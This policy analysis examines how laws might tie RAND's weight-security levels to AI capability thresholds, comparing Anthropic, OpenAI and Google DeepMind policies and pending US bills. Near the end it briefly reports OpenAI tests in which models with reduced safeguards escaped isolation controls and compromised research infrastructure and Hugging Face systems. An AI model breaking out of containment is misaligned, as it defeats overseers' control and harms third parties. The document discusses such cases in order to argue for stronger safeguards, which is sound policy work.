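# Linking legally required weight security levels to model capability thresholds

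## Model weights, security levels and capability thresholds

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. During training, a program runs large amounts of text and other data through the model and gradually adjusts billions of these numbers to improve the model's answers. The developer stores the final numbers in a file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. Some proposals would base the legally required level of security for this file on what the model can do. A model that could help someone build a weapon would need much stronger protection than one that could not.

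A rule that links required weight security to model capability needs a scale for each. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from a non-profit American research organisation, provides the usual security scale. It sorts attackers into five classes and defences into five matching security levels. Sella Nevo's team interviewed 32 experts from national security, the information security industry and AI companies, and checked their views against published records of real break-ins.

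### Why nobody can take back a stolen model

Model weights are attractive to steal because they are expensive to train and cheap to run. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with a running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At that price, $78 million would buy roughly 15 trillion tokens of output. These 2024 figures leave out the cost of talent and infrastructure, so they understate what a thief saves.

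Stolen model weights cannot be cancelled or reset like a stolen bank card or password. The thief can keep using the file, copy it or post it online. By 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024.

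A developer may not notice that its model weights have been stolen, because its own copy stays in place. In the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo described the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019 and which analysts attribute to a Russian espionage group. The intruders hid a backdoor in a routine software update that 18,000 organisations installed. From these they picked more than 200 high-value targets, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and had about 14 months of undetected access.

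Theft also removes most of the safeguards that make a commercial model safe to offer. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate filter programs that block some questions and answers, and monitor accounts and ban users who behave suspiciously. The filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they are not part of the stolen file. The trained refusals are part of it, but the thief can remove them with fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. Nevo's summary was that "there's almost nothing to stop an actor from being able to abuse the model".

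People who download an open-weight model, whose developer deliberately publishes the weights, are in the same technical position as someone who steals a model's weights. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, said of open-weight models in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that the safeguards a company builds around a closed model are gone once the user holds the weights.

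The thief may still need computers to run the model, some engineering skill and the model's architecture (the layout into which the numbers fit). Nevo called these "fairly small potatoes" beside the cost of producing the weights. A more serious doubt is whether a stolen model keeps its value when better ones appear every few months. He answered that this depends on the concern. In economic competition between countries, a stolen model does lose value, though it might still give the thief years of advantage. Its potential for misuse hardly declines, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has released a stronger one. This is a good reason for a rule aimed at misuse to consider what a model can do rather than how it ranks among its rivals.

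Weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. The file for a leading model runs to terabytes, so moving it takes time and leaves traces, and most people who use the model in their work never need to read the whole file. The architecture, by contrast, is simple enough for an engineer to remember. RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, reports that such insights sit in source code, documents, conversations and people's expertise, and that a brief talk can be enough to pass some of them on. The law could in principle cover both, but only weights form a single, bounded object.

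### Attackers and their methods

RAND's researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting at the weights, in nine groups: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking the access control system, bypassing it, using AI-specific attacks, reaching isolated networks or tapping signals, entering physically, compromising suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people. The methods range from tricking an employee into giving up a password to a military takeover of the building. The researchers included a vector if they found evidence that it had been used successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that never became public. The experts also said they knew of many more state operations than the press had reported, which suggests that a list based on public cases tends to be too short.

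A developer cannot make up for a gap in one group by spending more on another. For example, excellent guards at the data centre do not protect a spare copy of the weights that a researcher has left on a poorly protected server.

The RAND team then estimated how likely each kind of attacker would be to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company with basic security, on a scale from 1 (a chance of up to 20 per cent) to 5 (above 80 per cent). Tricking an employee scores 3 for an amateur and 5 for a criminal syndicate. Bribing one scores 1 for a lone professional hacker and 4 for a syndicate. Planting a spy as a job candidate scores 1 for a syndicate, 3 for a normal state operation and 5 for a state's top-priority operation. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, and a real theft would usually combine several such steps.

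Nine of the 38 methods score 1 for every attacker except states, although RAND gives the number as eight in one place and about a dozen in another. The nine include listening in on a machine's electrical or radio emissions and getting past guarded entrances. The scores roughly mark the middle of expert opinion. The experts largely agreed about lesser attackers but disagreed widely about what states can do, so the scores are least reliable for the attackers who matter most to national security.

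RAND calls its attacker classes operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, and describes each by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to them one to one.

| Class | Largest operation in the class | Typical attackers | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | SL1 |
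| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers; able groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people from varied professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
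| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5 |

The gap between OC4 and OC5 is wider than the numbering suggests. The leading states can mount an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only a handful of operations. The same government could target a developer with either class of operation, depending on how badly it wants the model.

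### What a security level requires

RAND's researchers assigned each protective measure to the level matching the lowest class of attacker that scores above 1 for the attack method it counters. A defence against planted job candidates therefore starts at SL4, because even a syndicate scores only 1 for that method. The researchers then adjusted the assignments over several rounds of expert comment. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

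SL2 is mostly ordinary good security practice, applied without gaps. A company at this level keeps its weights encrypted on servers, never on laptops. Staff who work with the weights log in using a physical security key, and an accredited outside firm tries to break in before the company treats the system as secure. These measures are not designed to stop a dishonest employee, and RAND lists insiders among the biggest risks to a company at SL2.

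SL3 adds protection against insiders, and even authorised staff can no longer read the weights directly. One of RAND's suggested designs lets researchers run any code in a sealed environment that limits how much data can leave, with a quota of perhaps one gigabyte a month each. Some leading models in 2024 already exceeded a terabyte, so one researcher smuggling out weights at the full quota would need more than 80 years. RAND cautioned that the real margin is smaller, because a compressed copy, or perhaps a quarter of the weights, might be enough for a thief. It advised developers to set limits as though the file were at most a tenth of its actual size.

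The SL3 benchmark also limits how many people have access: 100 with output-limited access, 50 with direct access on an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies. Nevo explained the arithmetic behind such caps in his interview. If a chief executive is 98 per cent sure of each of 50 employees, and each employee's honesty is independent of the others', the chance that none of them steals the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. That leaves a chance of nearly two-thirds that at least one of these highly trusted people steals them. The calculation applies to people who can read the whole file, so SL3 is meant to ensure that almost nobody can.

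SL4 relies on hardware rather than software for its critical protections, because it assumes that a state will have undisclosed flaws for any ordinary program. Every network connection out of the protected area runs through equipment that physically limits its speed, so that the total data leaving in a year stays below, for example, 5 per cent of the size of the weights. At 5 per cent a year, a full copy would take 20 years. Where it is available, the developer also uses confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area of its own circuitry. The chip runs only code that auditors have approved, and that code can output only the model's answers. The developer bans phones, laptops and memory sticks from the protected area.

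RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. In 2024 RAND judged that no organisation could yet reach SL5.

RAND defines each security level by the attackers it defeats, so an SL3 system is one that "can likely thwart" the operations in OC3. These lists are benchmarks, the experts' best estimate of the minimum needed to reach each level, and RAND wrote that they form neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company could implement every item for SL3 and still fall short because it set one up badly, or it could reach SL3 by different means. The lists will also become outdated as attackers improve, and RAND marked several AI-specific methods as likely to change very quickly.

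The experts agreed closely on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, and less closely on SL3. Their views on the top two levels ranged from the claim that the SL3 measures would already stop everyone to the claim that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

A legislator who copies the list into a statute gives inspectors something to check, but the listed measures may not stop a thief. Copying the definition instead would require the right result, but someone would then have to judge whether a company would defeat a syndicate or an intelligence agency that may never have attacked it.

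### Which models need which level

RAND's researchers wrote that the security levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required". The report's summary lists considerations that should inform the choice of level: how capable the model is, whether its abilities threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether others can already get comparable abilities elsewhere. It also mentions a lively debate over how much security different models need, if any. RAND suggested that in future the measures might depend on each model's assessed risk, or apply by default to potentially risky models that nobody had yet assessed. The 2026 study of algorithmic insights takes the same position, and RAND describes its framework as "conditional rather than prescriptive". Both frameworks describe what it would probably take to protect a secret against a given attacker, but not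 whether to protect it.

The third consideration, what others can already get, matters a great deal. Moonshot, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi K3 model and claims that it outperforms some closed frontier models in certain categories, but concedes that it trails the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. If a published model had the same dangerous ability as a closed one, protecting the closed model at SL4 would do little to reduce that danger. RAND likewise saw no value in securing copies of a model that its developer had already made public.

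### Thresholds and tiers

A capability threshold is a specified ability that, if a model has it, triggers stronger safeguards. A typical example is the ability to substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Determining whether a model has crossed a threshold requires testing the model and judging the results. Several AI companies have written such thresholds into their own policies, and Anthropic calls the matching sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs).

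A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can estimate a model's training computation before training begins, and an outsider can check the estimate against the number of chips and the hours they ran. But computation is only a proxy for capability. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation, and a small model that could help someone develop a pathogen would fall below the threshold.

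A tier links a capability threshold to a security level. If a model crosses the threshold, its developer must protect the weights at that level or higher. If a model crosses several thresholds, the strictest level applies. A tier determination is the decision that a model belongs in a given tier, and a wrong determination is called mis-tiering. Under-tiering leaves a dangerous model with weak protection. Over-tiering makes a developer spend money on defences that the model does not need, and at SL4 those defences also slow research.

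Choosing a security level for each capability requires judging who would steal the model and why. RAND puts well-resourced terrorist groups in OC3, so a model whose main danger is helping terrorists with a pathogen seems to call for SL3. A model that could find software flaws faster than a national intelligence agency would interest other agencies, which points to SL4 or SL5. These assignments are uncertain because a state might also steal the first model, for economic reasons or simply because it could, and then lose it to someone worse. Capability tests and RAND's scale don't determine how much weight to give that possibility, so whoever sets the tiers has to make and defend a judgment about attackers for each one.

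Supporters of tiers want the law to set a security level for each capability threshold. Others would let developers choose their own levels, as the companies with published policies do now. A third group would require the same minimum level of every developer the law covers, without capability tests. They disagree about whether testers can measure capability well enough to assign a level, whether developers can have the protection in place before the capability appears, who should decide which level applies, and whether a company can reach the required level and outsiders can verify that it has.

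## How AI developers match security to capability in their own policies

Several AI companies already tie the protection of their models to capability thresholds, in policies that they write, interpret and enforce themselves. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A legislature that wanted legal tiers could start from these documents, but to copy one it would need to know what finding triggers the protection, how strong the protection must be, and when it must be in place. The companies are fairly clear about the trigger and much less clear about the strength and timing.

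### Which attackers the protection should stop

Anthropic, like RAND, describes its security standards by the attackers they should stop. Under the 2025 text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, ASL-2 security was meant to stop opportunists, who take whatever is easy to steal. ASL-3 security had to protect against most attackers who specifically target the weights, including criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and hacktivists. It also had to protect against state hackers who use known techniques on many targets at once, but not against a state operation designed to break into Anthropic.

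Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard on 14 May 2025, days before first applying it to a model. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but a new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and any state-compromised insider (Anthropic, 2026, list of revisions). Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it matters on RAND's scale, where protection against insiders starts at SL3. ASL-3 therefore looks much like SL3 in its protection against outsiders but falls short of it against some of the company's own staff.

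In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding plan for security controls. Researchers would work through tools that give them no direct access to the weights, which resembles RAND's SL3 design. An employee who needed access would get it only temporarily, after giving a reason, confirming with a hardware device and getting a colleague's approval. The security team would plant fake copies of the weights as bait and search offices for listening devices. Outside specialists would simulate attacks, including attacks by insiders and through software suppliers. Unlike RAND's benchmark, the plan set no figures for how many people could have access or how much data could leave.

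The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical model creates a new kind of danger. For High models, OpenAI lists the security practices it will follow but doesn't name a RAND level or a class of attacker. The practices include several overlapping barriers, access limited to what each job needs, multi-factor authentication, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock on-call staff and regular outside audits. OpenAI intends them to work against both external and internal adversaries.

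Most of the security practices on OpenAI's list would fit within RAND's SL2, and general security standards such as ISO 27001 already call for many of them. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI follows each one but could not tell from the list whether together they would stop a criminal syndicate, because OpenAI does not state how strong any barrier must be.

Google DeepMind's framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels and recommends a security level from RAND's scale for each. The September 2025 version recommends roughly SL2 for models that give serious help with cyberattacks or with biological and other mass-casualty weapons, about SL3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI research, and about SL4 for one that can fully automate the work of a team of AI researchers. Google had by then rewritten the framework twice, so a newer version may set different levels.

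Under these levels, a model that could help a terrorist needs less protection than one that does research, which may reflect who would try to steal each. A rival state has a strong reason to take a system that could speed up its whole AI programme, which points to SL4. Google recommends the levels to the field, arguing that one company's security achieves much less if others with equally capable models do not match it.

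### What happens above the first threshold

The companies give the least detail about security for the most dangerous models. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its AI research threshold into a lower one for full automation of entry-level research work and a higher one for a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic made these changes to clarify which thresholds would require more than ASL-3. The next standard, ASL-4, would have to protect weights against state-level attackers, but Anthropic had described it in less detail than ASL-3.

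Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, effective 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which contain detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify the risk across all its deployed models. It also separated the safeguards it will pursue whatever others do from those it thinks the whole industry would need. It dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards fell short. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Protection above ASL-3, previously a condition Anthropic placed on its own future models, is now closer to an aim.

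Anthropic still uses capability thresholds, and it keeps revising them. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the threshold for AI research meant doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The earlier wording, about compressing two years of progress into one, could have meant doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and was the fourth version in about three months. A statute that copied any one version would soon have differed from the company's policy, and a statute that referred to the policy "as amended" would have let Anthropic change its own legal duty.

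OpenAI has a stricter rule for its top level, Critical. If a model reaches it, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework does not contain that standard. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, promised to revise the framework. Two weeks later the company classed its GPT-6 Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity under the existing thresholds. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), issued with the model, mentions stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints among the steps the company took. To turn these steps for one model into a general requirement, a legislator would have to decide how strict the isolation must be and which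 attackers it must stop.

The table shows which security level each company pairs with each capability threshold. The Anthropic column gives the pairs that applied before the 2026 rewrite, when the policy still matched each threshold to a numbered standard. The companies word their thresholds differently, so the findings in each row are similar but not identical.

| Finding about the model | Anthropic (2025 text) | OpenAI (version 2, 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
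|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons | ASL-3 security | High security controls | About SL2 |
| Helps experts or state programmes develop more dangerous weapons | More than ASL-3 | Halt development until a Critical standard exists | No separate threshold |
| Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems | No formal threshold | High security controls | About SL2 |
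| Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help | No formal threshold | Halt development until a Critical standard exists | No separate threshold |
| Does a substantial share of AI research work | ASL-3 security | High security controls | About SL3 |
| Fully automates AI research or dramatically speeds it up | More than ASL-3 | Halt development until a Critical standard exists | About SL4 |

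These are minimum commitments, and a company may protect a model better than its policy requires. In the OpenAI rows, a High finding in biology or cybersecurity requires High security controls, and also protection against misuse before outside customers get the model. A High finding in AI self-improvement requires only the security controls, which protect the company's systems and weights.

### When the duty begins

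OpenAI's framework shows how hard it would be to write the timing of security requirements into law. Models at the High capability level must have safeguards against misuse before release, but they must have "appropriate security controls as they are developed". Requiring security earlier makes sense because a thief can steal a checkpoint long before release. The rest of the framework mentions safeguards during development only for Critical models, so the earlier duty at High depends on that one clause. The word "appropriate" also leaves it unclear whether the full list of High practices applies from the first day of training.

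The formal finding on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold comes later. Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, uses the results to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study, and OpenAI's top leadership makes the final decision. A company that waited for this finding before strengthening security would leave the weights less protected for much of the training period.

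OpenAI can act sooner in two ways. It promises to start work on safeguards once a system appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding. It can also select a checkpoint for testing during development if it forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk before release. Both depend on the company's own predictions. A promise to start work on safeguards is also weaker than a promise to have them in place. A law based on this arrangement would have to state whether the duty begins with a forecast, the first test result or the start of training.

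### One finding at three companies

If testers found that a model could help a biology graduate make a known pathogen, and that the graduate could not have done so without it, OpenAI would classify the model as High, which would trigger the listed security practices. The same finding would trigger ASL-3 under Anthropic's 2025 policy and about SL2 under Google DeepMind's framework.

The three developers' policies offer different levels of protection against the same attacker. A terrorist group might pay ten experienced hackers to spend several months trying to steal a model, with a budget of $1 million. RAND would class this as an OC3 operation. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop such a group. Google recommends SL2, which is meant to stop only a lone professional, so it gives no assurance against the larger team. OpenAI has not committed to defeating any particular class of attacker, so the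 security measures it lists might or might not stop the group.

The ranking changes if the thief is a skilled employee with legitimate access to the systems that hold the weights. SL3 would cover this person, but ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders and SL2 does not cover them either. Of the three developers, only OpenAI lists internal adversaries for this finding without an exception, though its standard looks the least definite against the terrorist group. None of the three promises to stop a state's intelligence agency from taking a model at this level.

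OpenAI and Google might draw different conclusions from the same test result. OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools people had in 2021. That baseline stays the same as other companies publish stronger models, so a new model could cross the threshold while offering little that a criminal could not already get elsewhere. Google's threshold refers to additional expected harm at a severe scale, which leaves more room to judge that a model adds little. A regulator who wanted consistent tiers would need to set the baseline as well as the security level.

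The policies differ even more for a model that finds unknown flaws in well-defended systems and exploits them without human help. OpenAI's policy is to stop development until it has a suitable standard. Google's 2025 framework has only one cyber threshold, so it still recommends about SL2, which is far too weak to stop the intelligence agencies likely to want such a model. Anthropic's 2025 policy set no formal threshold for cyber ability, so such a model would get ASL-3 security only if another finding, for example in biology, triggered it.

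### How firm the commitments are

A company can also relax some of these pairings of capability and security after publishing them. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change, keep its protection stronger than the other developer's and share information showing that it is stronger. This reasoning resembles RAND's point that the right security level depends partly on what others can already obtain. A law would need a similar way to adjust, but someone other than the company that benefits would presumably make the decision.

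OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published in May 2026, serves as its safety framework under a California law on frontier AI and as a public summary for the European Union's code of practice. It sorts models into three tiers for each of three dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. The top two tiers for cyberattacks and weapons closely follow the High and Critical thresholds.

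OpenAI gives a single list of protections for weights, including encryption, approval by several people, detailed logging, staff screening and restricted outgoing connections, but assigns none of them to a particular tier. The document also omits the rule about halting development at Critical. If a model's remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will withhold it from deployment until further measures reduce the risk. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and as going beyond current legal requirements. The pairings of tier and requirement that a tiered law would enforce therefore appear in OpenAI's voluntary framework but not in the document it wrote to comply with the law.

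In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, tested how much these frameworks commit companies to do. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published each of the 780 scores with supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

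Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34 per cent, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers calculated that a company adopting the group's best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent. That figure is useful to a legislator because at least one company had already made each of those commitments in writing.

Two of the study's four categories relate directly to security tiers. Risk analysis and evaluation includes the "if-then" pairs in which a measured capability triggers a required strength of protection. The median score there was 17 per cent, and the hypothetical best company scored only 39 per cent, its lowest score in the four categories. Risk treatment includes measures to prevent the theft of weights. The median there was 21 per cent, and the hypothetical best company scored 54 per cent. These scores are only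 a rough guide to the quality of the security pairs, because the categories also cover matters such as defining an acceptable level of risk and preventing misuse by customers.

Stelling and colleagues also found similar gaps. Companies tended to promise to develop protections later, as OpenAI did at Critical, instead of specifying them in advance. Many hedged important decisions, such as whether to pause development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Some commitments weakened between versions without a clear justification.

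The researchers measured young AI policies against industries with decades of experience, and they acknowledged that low scores may be natural at this stage. They also noted that scoring involves subjective judgment and that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not its quality. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote this study, so people with a different idea of good risk management might have scored the same documents differently. The scores cover only written policies, and a company may protect its weights better or worse than its policy promises. The study came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so Anthropic's leading score is for a policy no longer in force.

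## The case for fixing in law a security level for each capability threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind require different levels of protection for models found to have much the same dangerous capabilities, and each company can rewrite its own policy. Supporters of legal tiers want a single public table that applies to every developer and lists dangerous capabilities with the protection each one requires. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American policy paper, sets out a plan of this kind under the heading "The more dangerous the AI, the stronger the safeguards".

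### A public hazard scale

The paper objects that companies now decide for themselves "which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough", and proposes giving that job to federal agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, would work with the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies to define a scale of hazard levels and the safeguards required at each. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months, with a plan for putting it into effect.

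Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, an arrangement modeled on the oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards while a model is in development. They would deal only with national security and stay out of content moderation and business decisions.

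The paper never mentions model weights. It calls for examiners to check that the safeguards fit each model's risk and "protect it from theft and misuse", and stealing a model means taking its weights. But it specifies no security level or class of attacker. It also treats theft and misuse together, although the filters that stop a dishonest customer do not stop a thief. The agencies would have to write separate requirements for each, and six months is a short time to do that.

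Much of the drafting for one level already exists. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turns SL3 into 262 security controls adapted from NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. The controls address 31 attack methods that RAND rates as highly feasible, and they are meant to stop organised criminals and insiders. RAND designed them so that a developer could put them in place step by step within six to 12 months. An agency could adopt this list for a middle hazard level, but it would have a harder time at SL4 and SL5, where RAND's experts disagreed.

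The paper is also vague about penalties. It proposes civil liability for companies that knowingly hide serious risks or misrepresent their systems' safety, but the proposal appears in a passage about AI for military and intelligence work. It is unclear what would happen to a developer that protected a commercial model's weights too weakly.

### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed parts of this plan. In 2025 Representative Darin LaHood backed the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would have the US National Security Agency (NSA) write a security playbook for AI developers and data centres. According to Fox News' *Rep. LaHood says new AI bill directs NSA to create 'security playbook'*, the agency would also "identify levels of security, if any" that would need substantial government involvement. *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*,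 Senator Mark Kelly's press release on the Senate version, describes the playbook as guidance, which developers could ignore.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026, after Gottheimer announced it in September. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to write rules for covered models. A developer would have to give the NSA access to such a model before its first release and before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after following the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed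 its deadline.

The review would give the government a finding about capability, but a tier also needs a security level, and MeriTalk's account includes no fixed level that follows from the finding. The NSA might recommend better protection for the weights, but the developer would learn what it had to do only at the end of the review. By then the weights would have existed for some time, and a thief could already have taken them.

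Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October is closer to a hazard scale. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that NIST would write risk-based standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, and that independent auditors would check compliance before release. The risks it lists include cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of control and agents that escape from test environments. Theft is not on the list, although risk-based standards could cover it.

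The November 2026 midterm elections improved the prospects for such bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The Senate majority is four short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, and both majorities are well short of the 290 representatives and 67 senators needed to override a presidential veto. President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and his June 2026 executive order on AI security ruled out mandatory licensing. A law with tiers would therefore need many Republican votes or a change in the White House's position.

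### Proportion

Supporters argue that protection should grow with danger because strong protection is expensive. Requiring SL4 of every developer would burden companies whose models could do little harm, but if the law required only SL2, a criminal syndicate could probably steal the most dangerous models. Tiered requirements can avoid both problems, provided that testers can place models in the correct tier.

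The framework also argues that an agreed scale must come first, because without one regulators cannot set requirements, examiners have nothing to enforce, and courts are less certain how to decide who is liable. OpenAI's list of security practices for High models supports this argument, because it doesn't give auditors a standard for how strong the security must be.

A model that is good at hacking can also weaken the security meant to protect it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal tests in which models running with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. RAND's five classes of attacker are all groups of people, but a model that can break out of its developer's test environment is another possible attacker,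 and it starts inside the developer's systems. So when a model is much better at hacking than its predecessor, outsiders have more reason to steal it, and the defences that were good enough for its predecessor may no longer be enough.

OpenAI concludes that governments should require developers to secure the systems they control, and should strengthen the rules "as capabilities evolve". That falls short of endorsing tiers, because a government could follow the advice by setting one minimum for all developers and raising it every year or two.

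### The same rule for rivals

A developer that takes time to improve its security falls behind one that doesn't. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on 30 November 2026 that his company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developer intends). The same day, he published an outline for legislation that, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough*, includes safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models further. Anthropic would gain from such a rule, since rivals would have to accept similar delays. That gain is a reason to read the proposal with some care, but the proposal also shows how a company can want to protect its models better and still hesitate to do it alone.

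OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards when a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without them. A common rule would remove the main reason for that right, but it would work only among developers that the law can reach. An American statute would not bind Moonshot, the Chinese publisher of Kimi K3, and if Moonshot released a model with the same dangerous ability, American developers could fairly ask what their extra security was for. Supporters can reply that the strongest closed models are still ahead of the published ones. The argument for a common rule is therefore strongest for abilities that only a few American companies' models have, and it weakens as those abilities spread.

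A shared rule would also end an advantage for companies that neglect security. If a terrorist group steals a model and uses it to make a pathogen, most of the harm falls on people who had no say in how the developer guarded its servers, while the developer keeps the money it saved. In a 16 September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. The signatories argue that technology companies have repeatedly shown they cannot set their own safety rules. Their main evidence is the summer's incidents with AI agents, and they do not mention weights or tiers. But their argument also applies to weights, because outsiders are even less able to see how well a company guards a file than how its product behaves.

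In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, Rob Wiblin says it is "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies, which would give it fuller access to the best models than the US government has. He says Congress could require companies to fix this before they train more powerful models. He lists this requirement among the measures both parties like, some of which might win 70 to 90 Senate votes. If he is right about the theft, the rule would need to require at least SL4, and RAND's estimate of six to 12 months applies only to SL3.

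### Notice of what the next model will need

With a published table, developers would know what to prepare for, which they don't under the US government's present method. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026), by a policy consultant, describes how a group led by the NSA has been working out a process for reviewing models before release, with no published criteria, and how the White House intends to keep the result secret. In the same months, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks before a wider launch. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic in June to require export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around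 their safety guardrails, and calls this the first direct use of US export controls on model weights.

De Mooy accepts that the government may review models with dangerous cyber abilities, but she objects to a process that depends on discretion. She contrasts it with older export law, under which the government has for decades published technical limits, such as the length of an encryption key in bits, while keeping its own assessment methods secret. A company could read the limit and work out its duties. She proposes that officials likewise publish the capabilities that trigger a review of an AI model and keep the detailed tests classified. Her subject is review before release, but a developer planning a secure data centre needs notice even more, since it must order equipment and redesign its network months ahead.

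Encryption is an easier case than AI, however, because an engineer chooses the length of a key before writing any code, while a developer learns what a model can do only by training and testing it. With a table of tiers, a company would know what security each test finding would require, but it would still have to guess which finding its next model will produce.

Published limits also encourage companies to stay just below them. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in 2022, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China to fall just inside the limits. Staying below a threshold would not always be bad for weight security. If a developer removed a model's ability to design pathogens to avoid SL3, the law would achieve much of its purpose, as long as the ability was really gone and a thief could not restore it with some extra training.

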